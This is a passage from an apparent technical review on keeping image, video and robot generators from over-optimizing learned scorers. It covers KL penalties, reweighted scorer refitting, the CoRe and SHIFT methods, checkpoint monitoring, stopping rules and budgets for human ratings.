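The stronger uniform penalty prevented most of the improvement, but a penalty can also reduce the improvement only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) collects results in which Flow-GRPO raised an image generator's PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one.

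A KL distance measures change without regard to whether the change is good. Raising the rate of correct ten-object images from 1% to 38% requires a KL distance of at least

0.38 × log(0.38/0.01) + 0.62 × log(0.62/0.99) ≈ 1.1 nats.

Raising the rate of a flaw from 1% to 38% requires the same distance, so a limit below 1.1 nats rules out both changes and a looser one permits both. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise argues that limiting the distance isn't enough. It adds a term that keeps updates aligned with the difference a prompt makes to the pretrained generator's predictions.

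Staying near familiar data also can't correct errors that the scorer makes there. In CbAS, a familiar but overrated design has a density ratio near 1 and a high P(S|x), so it keeps nearly its full weight. The wrong-drawer failures, for example, were already common before training. GARDO's check would probably miss them if Robometer were the training scorer and RoboReward the other, since both overrated them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score.

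### Choosing the reference and the strength

The simplest case is when a developer trains a scorer for one particular generator. If annotators compare videos from that generator, the scorer's training data will be much like the initial generator's output, and one reference can represent both. Real videos are a good addition when they are better than the generator's output. Samples from the initial generator are more suitable when the original data aren't available or when training should preserve the generator's style.

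A developer who borrows a scorer should first have people compare a few hundred pairs of the generator's own videos and check how often the scorer agrees with them. If agreement is much lower than on the scorer's published test set, a tighter KL penalty will only keep the search where the scorer is already unreliable. In that case, the developer can label more videos or add a penalty based on the scorer's own data, as Uehara and colleagues do.

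The strength of the KL constraint should depend on how common the desired behaviour already is. Making a behaviour nearly universal takes at least 1.6 nats if it starts at 20% of outputs and 4.6 nats if it starts at 1%. The KL distance measured during training will usually be larger, because it also includes changes along the denoising path that don't affect the finished video. A run that can't reach these minimums won't produce the improvement.

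Values of β from other papers are a poor guide, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. A developer can try several values a factor of ten apart in short runs and have people compare the results with the initial generator's videos for the same prompts. The best value is the one with the highest human ratings, regardless of its score or KL distance. If every value that noticeably changes the videos also lowers their ratings, the scorer is probably wrong about videos the generator already makes, and the developer needs to correct it.

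## Refitting the scorer while the search moves

A developer can correct a scorer during optimization by retraining it for the candidates the search has reached. Using human ratings of those candidates would be most direct, but collecting them takes time and money in every round. Protein and materials designers have instead reweighted their existing labels so that the most relevant ones have more influence on the scorer. Video researchers have trained the scorer on the generator's latest outputs, using assumed labels.

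### Reweighting old labels

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, call their version of reweighting autofocusing. It starts from the gap between predicted and true success. Let S be the event that a design meets its target, such as a critical temperature above some threshold, and let p be the distribution of designs the search currently proposes. The gap is

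E[|P(S|x) − P̂(S|x)|], averaged over designs x from p,

where P is the true chance of success and P̂ is the surrogate's prediction. If the gap is 0.05 and the surrogate predicts that 60% of the proposed designs will succeed, the true rate is between 55% and 65%. The average runs over p, so a surrogate with a small gap at the start of a search can have a large one later.

Nobody can compute this gap without measuring the new designs. But Fannjiang and Listgarten prove that it is at most √(ε/2), where ε is the average KL distance from the true distribution of measurements to the predicted one. To make ε small, the surrogate should fit designs from p as well as possible. The labelled designs come from a different distribution, p₀, so each one gets an importance weight,

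wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/p₀(xᵢ).

If the search now proposes a design five times as often as it occurred in the training data, that design gets a weight of five. After each step of the search, the method recomputes the weights and refits the surrogate to the same labels.

In the earlier example, true quality is x − x²/4. Suppose a designer measures designs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets values of 0, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. A straight line fitted to all four has a slope of 0.25, so the search keeps increasing x. Once the search reaches 2.5, the fit gives more weight to the designs at 2 and 3. A line through those two has a slope of −0.25, so the search turns back toward the peak at 2.

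Reweighting is useful when the surrogate is too simple or too biased to fit the whole curve but can fit part of it. It also needs labels in that part. In the original version of the example, all the measured designs lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so reweighting could lower the slope from 1 to about 0.9, which gives no sign of the peak.

### How many labels still count

As the search moves away from the data, a few examples take most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

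n_e = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, n_e is the number of examples. Suppose instead that a developer has 1,000 rated clips. The 10 that resemble the generator's current output have a weight of 50 each, and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1 each. The weights add up to 599 and their squares to about 25,010, so n_e is 599²/25,010, or about 14. A large video scorer fitted to the equivalent of 14 clips would mostly learn features specific to those clips.

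A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.2, the weights of 50 and 0.1 become 2.19 and 0.63, and n_e rises to about 946. However, this removes most of the correction, because the 10 relevant clips' share of the total weight falls from 83% to 3%, close to the 1% they would have with no weighting.

Limiting the search also keeps n_e up. The ideal distribution in conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) stays near the training data. Its n_e equals the number of labelled designs times the share of them expected to pass the threshold, so if that share is 1%, 10,000 labelled designs give an n_e of 100. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest skipping the refit or ending the search when n_e gets too low, although they did neither in their experiments.

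### Better designs with larger errors

Fannjiang and Listgarten tested autofocusing on superconductors. They fitted a tree-based model to 21,263 measured materials and used its predictions as the ground truth. The surrogates were ensembles of three neural networks, trained on simulated materials based on the 80% of the data with critical temperatures below 73.8 K. They ran six search methods with a fixed surrogate and with one refitted using weights raised to the power 0.2. They then took the fifth of the designs with the highest surrogate scores and looked up their ground-truth temperatures.

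Refitting raised the median true temperature for all six methods. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over ten trials. DbAS is CbAS without the restriction to familiar designs, and CMA-ES is a standard evolutionary search.

| Search method | Median, fixed | Median, refitted | Prediction error, fixed | Prediction error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 17.2 K | 12.9 K |
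| DbAS | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 29.6 K | 24.5 K |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 7.4 K | 12.7 K |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 K | 50.2 K | 27,493 K | 9,500 K |

With CbAS, the share of selected designs that beat the best training label rose from 0.11% to 3.78%, so a laboratory that could test a few hundred selected designs would have a good chance of finding an improvement.

In the most informative case, reward-weighted regression, refitting improved the designs by 28 K even though the surrogate's error rose from 7.4 to 12.7 K and the rank correlation between predicted and true temperatures fell from .92 to .65. The two errors were measured on different designs, and choosing the search with the lower error would have meant keeping the worse one. The fixed surrogate's error was about the same as on held-out data from the training distribution, so its search had probably hardly moved from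 that distribution. With refitting, the search reached better materials that were harder to predict.

Without flattening, CbAS still reached 73.2 K, but the gain for CMA-ES shrank from 8 K to 3 K and was no longer statistically significant. Fannjiang and Listgarten think CMA-ES moves too freely for the weights to stay reliable. They recommend combining autofocusing with a method such as CbAS that restricts the search. As in the other superconductor tests, no one tested the designs in a laboratory.

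### The same correction for language models

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply the idea to preference models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each training example compares two answers from the initial policy. Its weight is the probability that the current policy generates both answers, divided by the same probability for the initial policy. They refit the reward model by minimizing the usual preference loss with these weights, then train the policy against it for another round.

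The team used a larger reward model as the ground truth to label the training pairs and judge the results. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time after three rounds with refitting. A 6.9-billion-parameter model went from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. Refitting added less than a fifth to the running time.

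It is less clear that the weights produced these gains, because the team flattened them by raising them to the power 0.001. The chatbot answers were 106 tokens long. If the current policy makes every token in a pair of such answers 10% more likely than the initial policy did, the pair's raw weight is about 600 million. After flattening, the weight is 1.02, so the pair counts only 2% more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

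The method also resets the KL penalty after each round to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately, with one random seed.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With a moving KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| With a moving reference and refitting, two rounds | 68.6% |
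| With a moving reference and refitting, three rounds | 71.7% |

The moving reference alone accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. The other 4 may come from importance weighting, but win rates varied by 2 or 3 points between seeds in the main experiment, and the ablations don't include a reward model refitted with equal weights. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole recipe but only weak evidence for the weighting.

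For a video generator, the weights are also hard to compute. Ackermann and colleagues need the probability that the initial policy would write each answer in the training data. A language model gives this probability directly, but a video generator usually doesn't, and VideoAlign's training clips came from 12 different generators. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest estimating the weights with a classifier instead. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of old and current clips gives an old clip an 80% chance of being current, the clip's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

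This works only while old and current clips overlap. In the fixed-scorer run where only 1.3% of nearest neighbours came from the other group, a classifier could have distinguished generated clips from reference clips almost perfectly, so nearly every reference clip would have had a weight close to zero, leaving almost no data for refitting the scorer.

### Refitting on the generator's own outputs

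Training the scorer on current outputs solves the overlap problem, but those outputs have no labels. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with one that generates its own labels. It samples ten answers to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from any other. In three of four settings, this did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning with the outdated scorer. On the main summarization task, its win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

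Su and colleagues developed CoRe for video after a fixed latent scorer had failed within a few hundred updates. It assumes that a generated clip is worse than a good reference clip for the same prompt. Each iteration has two stages:

1. With the generator frozen, the scorer takes ten training steps. Each step uses a newly generated clip, a good reference clip and a bad one.
2. With the scorer's own layers frozen, the generator takes one step, using the gradient of the new score.

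The scorer's steps are relatively cheap because only its last layers change. Write a for the good clip's score, b for the bad clip's and g for the generated clip's. The scorer's loss is

log(1 + e^(g − a)) + ½ · log(1 + e^(b − a)).

The first term trains the scorer to rank the good clip above the generated one. On its own, this term could produce a scorer that only detects generated video, perhaps from a faint texture viewers wouldn't notice. The generator would then learn to remove the texture without making better videos. The second term also trains the scorer to distinguish good reference clips from bad ones. Neither term compares the generated clip with the bad one, so how the scorer ranks those two depends on what it learns from the other comparisons.

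The generator's loss has three parts. The first is max(0, a − g), where a is the good clip's score and g is the generated clip's score. It falls to zero once the generated clip scores as high as the good one, so this term doesn't reward a higher score. The second, a kernel anchor, pulls the generated clip's internal features toward the good clip's. The third continues the generator's original training on the reference clips.

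Su and colleagues call the reference clips real videos, but they take them from *VideoDPO* (2024), which made its pairs by generating several videos for each prompt and keeping those an automatic scorer rated highest and lowest. If CoRe uses the pairs unchanged, its "real" videos are generated ones, and its good and bad labels come from another automatic scorer. The same probably applies to the "real" videos in the team's fixed-scorer runs. Human judgement would then enter the process only through whatever data that other scorer was trained on.

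### What CoRe's ablations show

Refitting alone didn't prevent collapse. In one set of runs, the team refitted the scorer but left out the kernel anchor and trained the generator to reach a fixed score of 0.9 out of 1. The motion measure fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 70.83 at step 400 and 16.67 at step 450. With a lower learning rate, it fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750.

The fixed target of 0.9 seems to be part of the problem. The refitted scorer hardly separated the two kinds of clip and gave both about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and the score term kept pushing it at every update. With the relative target, the score term was zero on 44% of steps.

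The table compares generator losses from the appendix with the paper's main result. All versions except the untuned generator and the main result start from the same partly trained checkpoint. The last column shows the average of six VBench measures.

| Version | Step | Motion | Imaging quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Refitted scorer, fixed target | 500 | 56.9 | 64.1 | 79.1 |
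| Refitted scorer, relative target | 500 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Relative target and kernel anchor | 600 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 81.0 |
| The same, weaker kernel anchor | 600 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 81.4 |
| CoRe, headline result | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

The relative target kept motion at its original level but didn't raise it by much. The large gain came with the kernel anchor, which Su and colleagues say makes the generator copy the camera and object motion of the reference clip for the same prompt. Much of CoRe's improvement in motion therefore comes from imitating the reference clips, while refitting and the relative target help prevent collapse.

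The final imaging quality of 64.4 is 3.5 points below the untuned generator's. On the full benchmarks, CoRe raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92 and the VBench-2.0 total from 56.3 to 58.03, but the evaluation included no human ratings.

The headline result is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists scores "for every run". The headline scores are better than those of both listed runs of the full method on all six measures, and those runs' average is no higher than the untuned generator's. A motion score of 86.72% isn't possible with 72 test videos, since 62 moving videos would give 86.1% and 63 would give 87.5%. The figure of 83.72 isn't possible either. Errors of a few points wouldn't change the finding that motion collapsed without the anchors, but they could change how much CoRe improves on the untuned generator.

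The paper's two tables also disagree about the fixed scorer at step 500. One gives 54.17 for motion and 67.07 for imaging quality, and the other gives 67.06 and 60.01. The tables probably describe different runs, although Su and colleagues don't say so. The first run kept training the generator on reference clips. The appendix identifies the second as an earlier team's method with a frozen scorer and lists its motion score as 68.1, the same as before training, so 67.06 is probably a misprint for 68.06.

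### An adversarial scorer for motion

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the simpler assumption that real video has perfect motion. It trains two scorers to tell real videos from generated ones. One takes as input how pixels change between neighbouring frames, and the other takes the paths of tracked points through the whole clip. Neither is given ordinary images, which makes it harder for them to succeed by spotting irrelevant details. The scorers keep training on the generator's latest outputs, and the generator keeps training on real videos.

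SHIFT uses the score only to decide how strongly to reinforce each generated clip, whereas CoRe passes the scorer's gradient to the generator. SHIFT's generator therefore can't follow the gradient to small changes that fool the scorer, but it can still learn from clips that happen to fool the scorer.

An ideal scorer of this kind outputs log(p_real/p_gen), where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of a kind of clip among real and generated videos. If a motion appears in 20% of real clips and 5% of generated ones, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. As the generator produces more of it, the score falls, reaching zero when the shares match and turning negative beyond that. A fixed scorer would keep rewarding the same motion. But the ideal score depends only on how common a kind of clip is in each set, so it doesn't reward making better videos than those in the real dataset.

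Ye, Yang and colleagues used Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image, to test the effect of updating the scorers. FVD estimates the distance between sets of generated and real videos, so a lower value is better.

| Scorers | Updated during training? | Appearance | Motion | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | – | 83.68 | 85.89 | 396 |
| Neighbouring frames | No | 82.53 | 87.18 | 472 |
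| Neighbouring frames | Yes | 83.06 | 87.28 | 451 |
| Both | No | 82.48 | 89.31 | 460 |
| Both | Yes | 83.63 | 86.98 | 402 |

Updating the scorers reversed much of the damage to appearance and FVD, but didn't in itself improve motion. With both scorers, the motion measure fell by more than 2 points, although a separate measure of the amount of motion rose from 4.14 to 4.35. The last row is close to the untuned generator on every measure, so updating may have worked partly by letting the generator change less.

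In the main comparison, SHIFT raised the overall VBench score from 84.41 to 84.69. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the same real videos is clearer in the amount of motion, which fell from 4.39 to 2.69 with ordinary fine-tuning but was 4.40 with SHIFT. Training on real footage can therefore make videos more static even when there is no scorer to exploit.

### When assumed labels are wrong

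CoRe and SHIFT both treat generated clips as worse than reference clips, but nobody has checked this for any particular pair. The assumption is reasonable when the generator is poor, but becomes less reasonable as training improves the generator.

Suppose people would prefer the generated clip in 30% of pairs. If their real choices were the labels, a preference model whose only input was which clip was generated would converge to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the reference clip. With assumed labels, the reference clip wins every pair, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The scorer becomes more certain that the reference clip is better, which is false in 30% of pairs. CoRe's relative target limits the harm by ignoring any lead over the reference clip, but it gives the scorer no information about which generated clips are good.

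The assumption is even riskier for robots. A policy can complete a task in a way that no demonstration shows, and a scorer trained to rank every attempt below the demonstrations would penalize that success. A person can often tell whether an attempt succeeded by watching it. In the dish-rack experiment, someone could have checked all 51 of RoboReward's success signals and used the false ones to correct the scorer.

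For video, fresh human ratings are worth buying in three situations. The first is when the effective sample size has fallen sharply, or a classifier can easily separate current clips from the scorer's training data, because the old labels provide little information about the current clips. The second is when people often prefer the generated clips to the reference ones. A blind comparison of 200 pairs estimates that rate to within about 7 percentage points. The third is when the developer wants something the reference clips don't show, such as a new visual style, because resembling them is the wrong goal in that case.

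The most useful comparisons are between current clips made for the same prompt, including some that the scorer rates highly. They provide information about which of the generator's outputs are better, which assumed labels can't do. If a developer buys 500 pairs and adds them to VideoAlign's 182,000, the dataset grows by less than 0.3%, so with equal weights the new pairs would hardly affect the fit. Giving each new pair a weight of 100 raises their share of the total weight to about 22% and leaves an effective sample size of about 10,400. The developer can set some of the new pairs aside to check whether this weight is too high.

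Neither CoRe nor SHIFT was tested with fresh human ratings, so we don't know how often a video scorer needs them. Su and colleagues argue that new labels can't keep up with a generator that leaves the scorer's data within a few hundred updates, but this assumes that training continues while people rate the clips. A developer can instead pause the run, collect the ratings, refit the scorer and resume. In the two runs without the kernel anchor, motion had collapsed by step 450 in one and step 750 in the other, so a pause every thousand steps would have come too late.

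## Monitoring, stopping and confirming the result

Whether the scorer stays fixed or changes during training, developers have to decide when to stop and which version of the generator to keep. They can't base either decision on the training score alone, because it can keep rising after quality has started to fall. They need other measurements, and they can run automatic ones far more often than human evaluations.

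### What to log at each checkpoint

| Measurement | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Average for generated videos and for real ones with the same prompts | Generated videos pull ahead of real ones |
| A scorer not used in training | Run it on the same generated videos | It falls while the training score rises |
| Distance from the initial policy | KL distance | It passes the point where earlier runs got worse |
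| Diversity | Average difference between videos for one prompt | A steady fall |
| Named failures | Software for static clips, human labels for wrong-object errors | Any rise, even if successes also rise |
| Ground truth | Blind comparison with the initial generator's videos | The win rate levels off or falls |

The training score isn't enough to monitor a run. In the anchored run that Su and colleagues recorded with a fixed scorer, motion fell over the first 500 steps, while the score rose slightly, which looked like slow, healthy progress. By step 500, the lead of generated latents over real ones had grown from 0.115 to 0.199. The spread of the generated latents in the scorer's features, as a multiple of the real latents' spread, had fallen from 1.16 to 0.76. Over the next 500 steps the spread barely changed, but motion fell even faster. In this run, the shrinking spread was therefore an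 early sign of damage but a poor measure of its severity.

Automatic measurements should be frequent, because videos from one of the team's other runs lost most of their motion within 50 steps. Developers should also measure the exact weights they plan to release. Many keep a running average of the generator's weights alongside the latest ones, and the two sets can produce different results. When Su and colleagues continued training from one checkpoint for 100 steps, 42 of the 72 test videos moved with averaging and 34 without it.

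Detecting a change in failure rates takes more attempts than developers might expect. In the simulated drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25% of attempts. The researchers used 512 attempts, which is enough to clearly distinguish the rise from chance, but with 100 attempts before training and 100 after, it would have been only just distinguishable.

### Why a second scorer is a weak check

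A second learned scorer takes little compute to run, but it often makes the same mistakes as the first. When the two scorers' errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, optimization that raises the first scorer's error by some amount raises the second's by roughly ρ times that amount.

Suppose training raises the first score by 2 points while true quality falls by 0.5, so the first scorer's over-prediction grows by 2.5 points. If ρ is 0.8, the second scorer's over-prediction grows by 2 points and its score rises by 1.5, which appears to confirm an improvement even though the videos got worse. The second score would fall only if ρ were below 0.2.

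Shared training data raises this correlation because both scorers learn the same raters' habits and have the same gaps. A shared architecture or pretrained network also raises it, since neither scorer can detect a detail missing from the network's features.

A developer can estimate ρ by collecting human ratings for a few hundred random videos, converting both scorers' outputs to the rating scale, and correlating the two sets of errors. The estimate may be too low for later checkpoints, because training has favoured errors that were rare in the initial videos.

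A second scorer is therefore more useful for detecting errors than for confirming improvement, because the developer learns little when both scores rise. If the second score falls while the training score rises, at least one of the scorers is wrong about the change, and people should look at the videos.

### Three rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is to fix the number of steps in advance. Trabucco and colleagues use 50 steps both to train their conservative scorer and to search with it, and they keep the last design without looking for a better one along the way. The step size also has to be the same in training and search, since steps twice as large would take the search about twice as far. An ordinary preference model has no such training, so a fixed number of steps is only a guess.

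A distance budget stops training at a chosen KL distance. Aouad and colleagues propose a budget that grows like log(pM), where M is again the number of training comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. For VideoAlign's 182,000 comparisons, with p = 1, their upper limit on the possible gain stops growing at a KL distance of 12.8 nats. The gain they prove achievable, up to a constant factor, stops growing at 6.4 nats. If one video in a thousand is relevant to a prompt, the upper limit stops growing at 5.9 nats. Nobody has measured p for video, so the formula leaves a wide range of possible budgets.

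It also marks the point where more distance stops helping, but harm can begin much sooner. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures were already increasing at about 2 nats. A developer can set a better budget by doing a pilot run, finding the distance at which human ratings peaked, and reusing that distance with the same generator, scorer and optimizer. A higher training score at a given distance does not justify a larger budget, because the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested raised that score without raising the gold reward.

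The third rule is to stop when measured ground truth falls. This tracks the quality people want, but the measurement is noisy when the sample is small. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/n), so with 100 comparisons it is 5 percentage points and the 95% margin is about ±10. If two checkpoints are each compared with the initial generator 100 times, the margin on the difference between their win rates is about ±14 points. Even if the two were equally good, the later one would score at least 10 points lower about 8% of the time.

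Comparing the two checkpoints directly is more sensitive than comparing each with the initial generator. If one beats the initial generator 60% of the time and the other 50%, the usual preference model predicts that the first will beat the second 60% of the time. That is 10 points above an even split, the same size as the difference between the two win rates, but 100 direct comparisons measure it to within ±10 points instead of ±14.

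| Stopping rule | Requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | A scorer trained against a search of the same length and step size | Arbitrary for other scorers |
| Distance budget | A pilot run with human ratings | Allows harmful changes within the budget |
| Fall in ground truth | New human ratings or physical trials | Noisy, and late if checkpoints are far apart |

A developer can combine the rules by setting a distance budget as an outer limit and using ground truth to choose a checkpoint within it. Saved checkpoints let the developer go back, so training past the suspected peak wastes only computing time. But on a real robot, extra attempts take hours and can break things.

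### Predictions propose and measurements decide

Ma and Zhao set out a separation rule for any search that uses a surrogate. The developer may use predictions in any way to choose what to try next, but must use only true measurements to decide which candidates to reject, when to stop, which candidate to report and what value to claim for it. They prove that, under this rule and with valid confidence intervals, a poor surrogate can waste measurements but can't make the conclusions less reliable, even if someone built it to mislead the search.

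They also give an example in which treating predictions as human ratings guarantees the wrong answer. Suppose two videos have true qualities of 0 and 1, and a scorer gives them 1 and 0. A developer repeatedly records each prediction as if it were a new human rating and computes a confidence interval with a half-width of 1/√k after k entries. After five entries each, the worse video's interval is 0.55 to 1.45 and the better one's is −0.45 to 0.45. The intervals don't overlap, so the procedure selects the worse video without any human ratings.

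Their experiment on tuning a gradient-boosting model shows a less extreme failure. They trained a surrogate only on settings of below-median quality and used it to pick a setting with no further checks. The surrogate predicted a performance of 0.43 for that setting, but the true value was 0.34. The gap was 22% of the range of performance, and the setting fell short of the best one by 38% of that range.

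The same surrogate did less damage when it only proposed settings and the team recommended the best setting measured so far. For most of the run its proposals were worse than random ones, but the team didn't rely on its predictions for any recommendation. With a surrogate trained on representative data, the search reached the target quality after 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random search.

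The rule doesn't require a formal proof that the chosen candidate is the best. In the same task, proving that a setting was within 5% of the range of the best one took 480,555 noisy measurements on average, while the ordinary search used 340. The number of comparisons needed to separate finished checkpoints of a generator rises steeply as they get closer in quality. Two checkpoints whose win rates differ by 10 points need about 190 comparisons each, and a 5-point difference requires about 770 each.

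### Conformal intervals for designed candidates

The separation rule allows predictions in the final judgement if true measurements correct them. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed such a correction for proteins in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, extending conformal prediction to cases where a model fitted to the measured proteins has chosen the new one.

Their method tries each possible value y of the new protein's brightness. It adds the protein to the data with the label y and measures the error a model fitted to the other proteins makes in predicting y. If this error isn't unusually large compared with the errors for the measured proteins, the interval includes y. The method weights each error by a density ratio, as autofocusing does.

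In tests on fluorescent proteins, the intervals, which were meant to contain the measured value 90% of the time, did so at close to that rate and never more than 92.4% of the time. They were also a guide to when to stop optimizing. For red fluorescence, the predicted brightness kept rising as the team optimized harder, but beyond a moderate setting the interval's lower end became less likely to exceed the brightness of a known parent protein. For blue fluorescence, harder optimization remained worthwhile.

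When a search goes too far, the intervals remain valid but become too wide to be useful. In a second test, on proteins that form the shell of a virus, the team set aside 10,000 measured sequences to calibrate a neural network. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins had infinitely wide intervals.

For video, the guarantee would need four conditions:

- The rated videos are independent random draws from a known source.
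- Raters judge a given video by the same standard before and after training.
- The developer knows how much more likely the trained generator is to make each video than the source of the rated ones.
- Every kind of video that the trained generator makes could also have come from that source.

A careful developer can arrange the first two. The third is hard for a trained video generator, and the fourth fails once training produces videos unlike any in the rated set.

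Best-of-N sampling is an exception because its density ratio is known to be N·u^(N−1), where u is again the fraction of the generator's videos that score no higher. But with N = 100, 5,000 ratings of random videos have an effective sample size of only about 100. With 300 ratings and a 90% target, about two-thirds of the top picks would get infinite intervals. Rating the top picks themselves, as in the audit, needs far fewer ratings.

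### Choosing among training settings

Developers usually need to know whether a whole set of outputs is good enough, which doesn't require an interval for each one. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, test a menu of design methods and settings against a target such as "the average design scores at least τ". For each setting, the estimate is

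average prediction for new designs + weighted average of (true value − prediction) on held-out data,

where the weights are again density ratios. If a generator's videos have an average predicted rating of 4.2 and the weighted correction is −0.5, the estimate is 3.7. The method then tests whether the estimate is convincingly above τ, and the test gets stricter as the menu grows. With four checkpoints and a 10% limit on the chance of any wrong approval, each checkpoint has to pass at 2.5%.

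One simulation used a menu of 101 settings for designing a small protein, and every possible sequence had a measured value. For most targets, relying on predictions alone led to a wrong approval in every trial. With 5,000 held-out measurements and known density ratios, the method kept wrong approvals below the 10% limit, but it often approved nothing for the most demanding targets.

In a second simulation, on RNA design, the team had to estimate the ratios. Wrong approvals exceeded 10% for all but the easiest targets, although the wrongly approved settings usually came close to the target. A conformal alternative with a similar guarantee approved no settings in either simulation.

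Video developers can avoid the density ratio by rating random videos from the checkpoint they are judging. Every weight is then 1, and the scorer only makes the estimate more precise. If scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.6, and the developer rescales the scores to fit the ratings, 100 ratings plus scores for many unrated videos are about as informative as 156 ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.3, they are about as informative as 110. Over-optimization may weaken the correlation and reduce this benefit, but the ratings still correct the scorer's average error.

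### A plan for 1,000 human ratings

The following plan divides 1,000 judgements among three decisions. A judgement is either a rating of one video or a comparison of two.

| Stage | Judgements | What people judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | The top pick from each of 300 pools | Whether to use the scorer |
| Four checkpoints | 100 each | Checkpoint against initial generator | When to stop and which checkpoint to keep |
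| After that choice | 300 | Chosen checkpoint against initial generator, on new prompts | Whether to release it |

The plan uses the first 300 ratings to audit top picks at the 1% standard or, for a preference model, to set a rating floor instead. With 300 pools, the floor is the 12th-lowest rating, and at most 8% of later top picks should fall below it. Neither result applies to the generator after training, so the plan saves most of its judgements for later.

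If the scorer fails the audit, the developer has to replace it or retrain it with new labels, which should cover a wide range of videos. In one of Ma and Zhao's simulated design problems, a surrogate trained on labels for its own top predictions needed 1,800 labels to qualify for a guarantee on its choices, while one trained on labels for random candidates needed 600. The retrained scorer then needs a new audit, which would use up the 300 judgements meant for the final test.

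At each checkpoint, people compare 100 pairs of videos without knowing which generator made which video. Each pair should have its own prompt. With 20 prompts, five pairs per prompt, and a correlation of 0.3 between results for the same prompt, the 100 comparisons would provide only about as much information as 45 independent ones.

The developer then picks one checkpoint, usually the one with the highest win rate. This repeats the selection error described by Smith and Winkler, with checkpoints as the options. If all four checkpoints were exactly as good as the initial generator, the highest measured win rate would still average 55%. There would be an 11% chance that at least one reached 60%, which on its own would look like a clear improvement.

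A made-up example shows the effect when the checkpoints do differ.

| Checkpoint | True win rate | Result of 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 51% |
| 2 | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 56% | 63% |
| 4 | 47% | 49% |

The developer picks checkpoint 3. This choice lowers the true win rate by only 2 points, but reporting 63% would overstate the result by 7 points. The developer did not use the last 300 comparisons to choose the checkpoint, so they give an unbiased estimate, with a margin of about ±6 points. If the true win rate is 58%, 300 comparisons also have about an 80% chance of showing that the checkpoint beats the initial generator, compared with less than 40% for 100 comparisons.

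Splitting the last 300 comparisons evenly between two finalists and keeping the winner would bring back some of the bias. If the finalists were equally good, the higher win rate would be about 2 percentage points too high on average.

Raters can also label specific kinds of failure in the final videos. If none of the 300 videos from the chosen checkpoint shows a particular failure, its rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. For more common failures, raters should label the initial generator's videos in the same way, because a checkpoint can win more comparisons overall while making one kind of error more often.

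The developer should write down the standard for release before seeing the final results. One reasonable standard is that the whole 95% interval for the win rate lies above 50%, which requires a measured win rate of about 56%. If the result is 54%, the developer could buy another 300 comparisons to test the runner-up checkpoint, but that test counts as a second attempt. A checkpoint no better than the initial generator passes about 2.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of two such checkpoints passes is about 5%.
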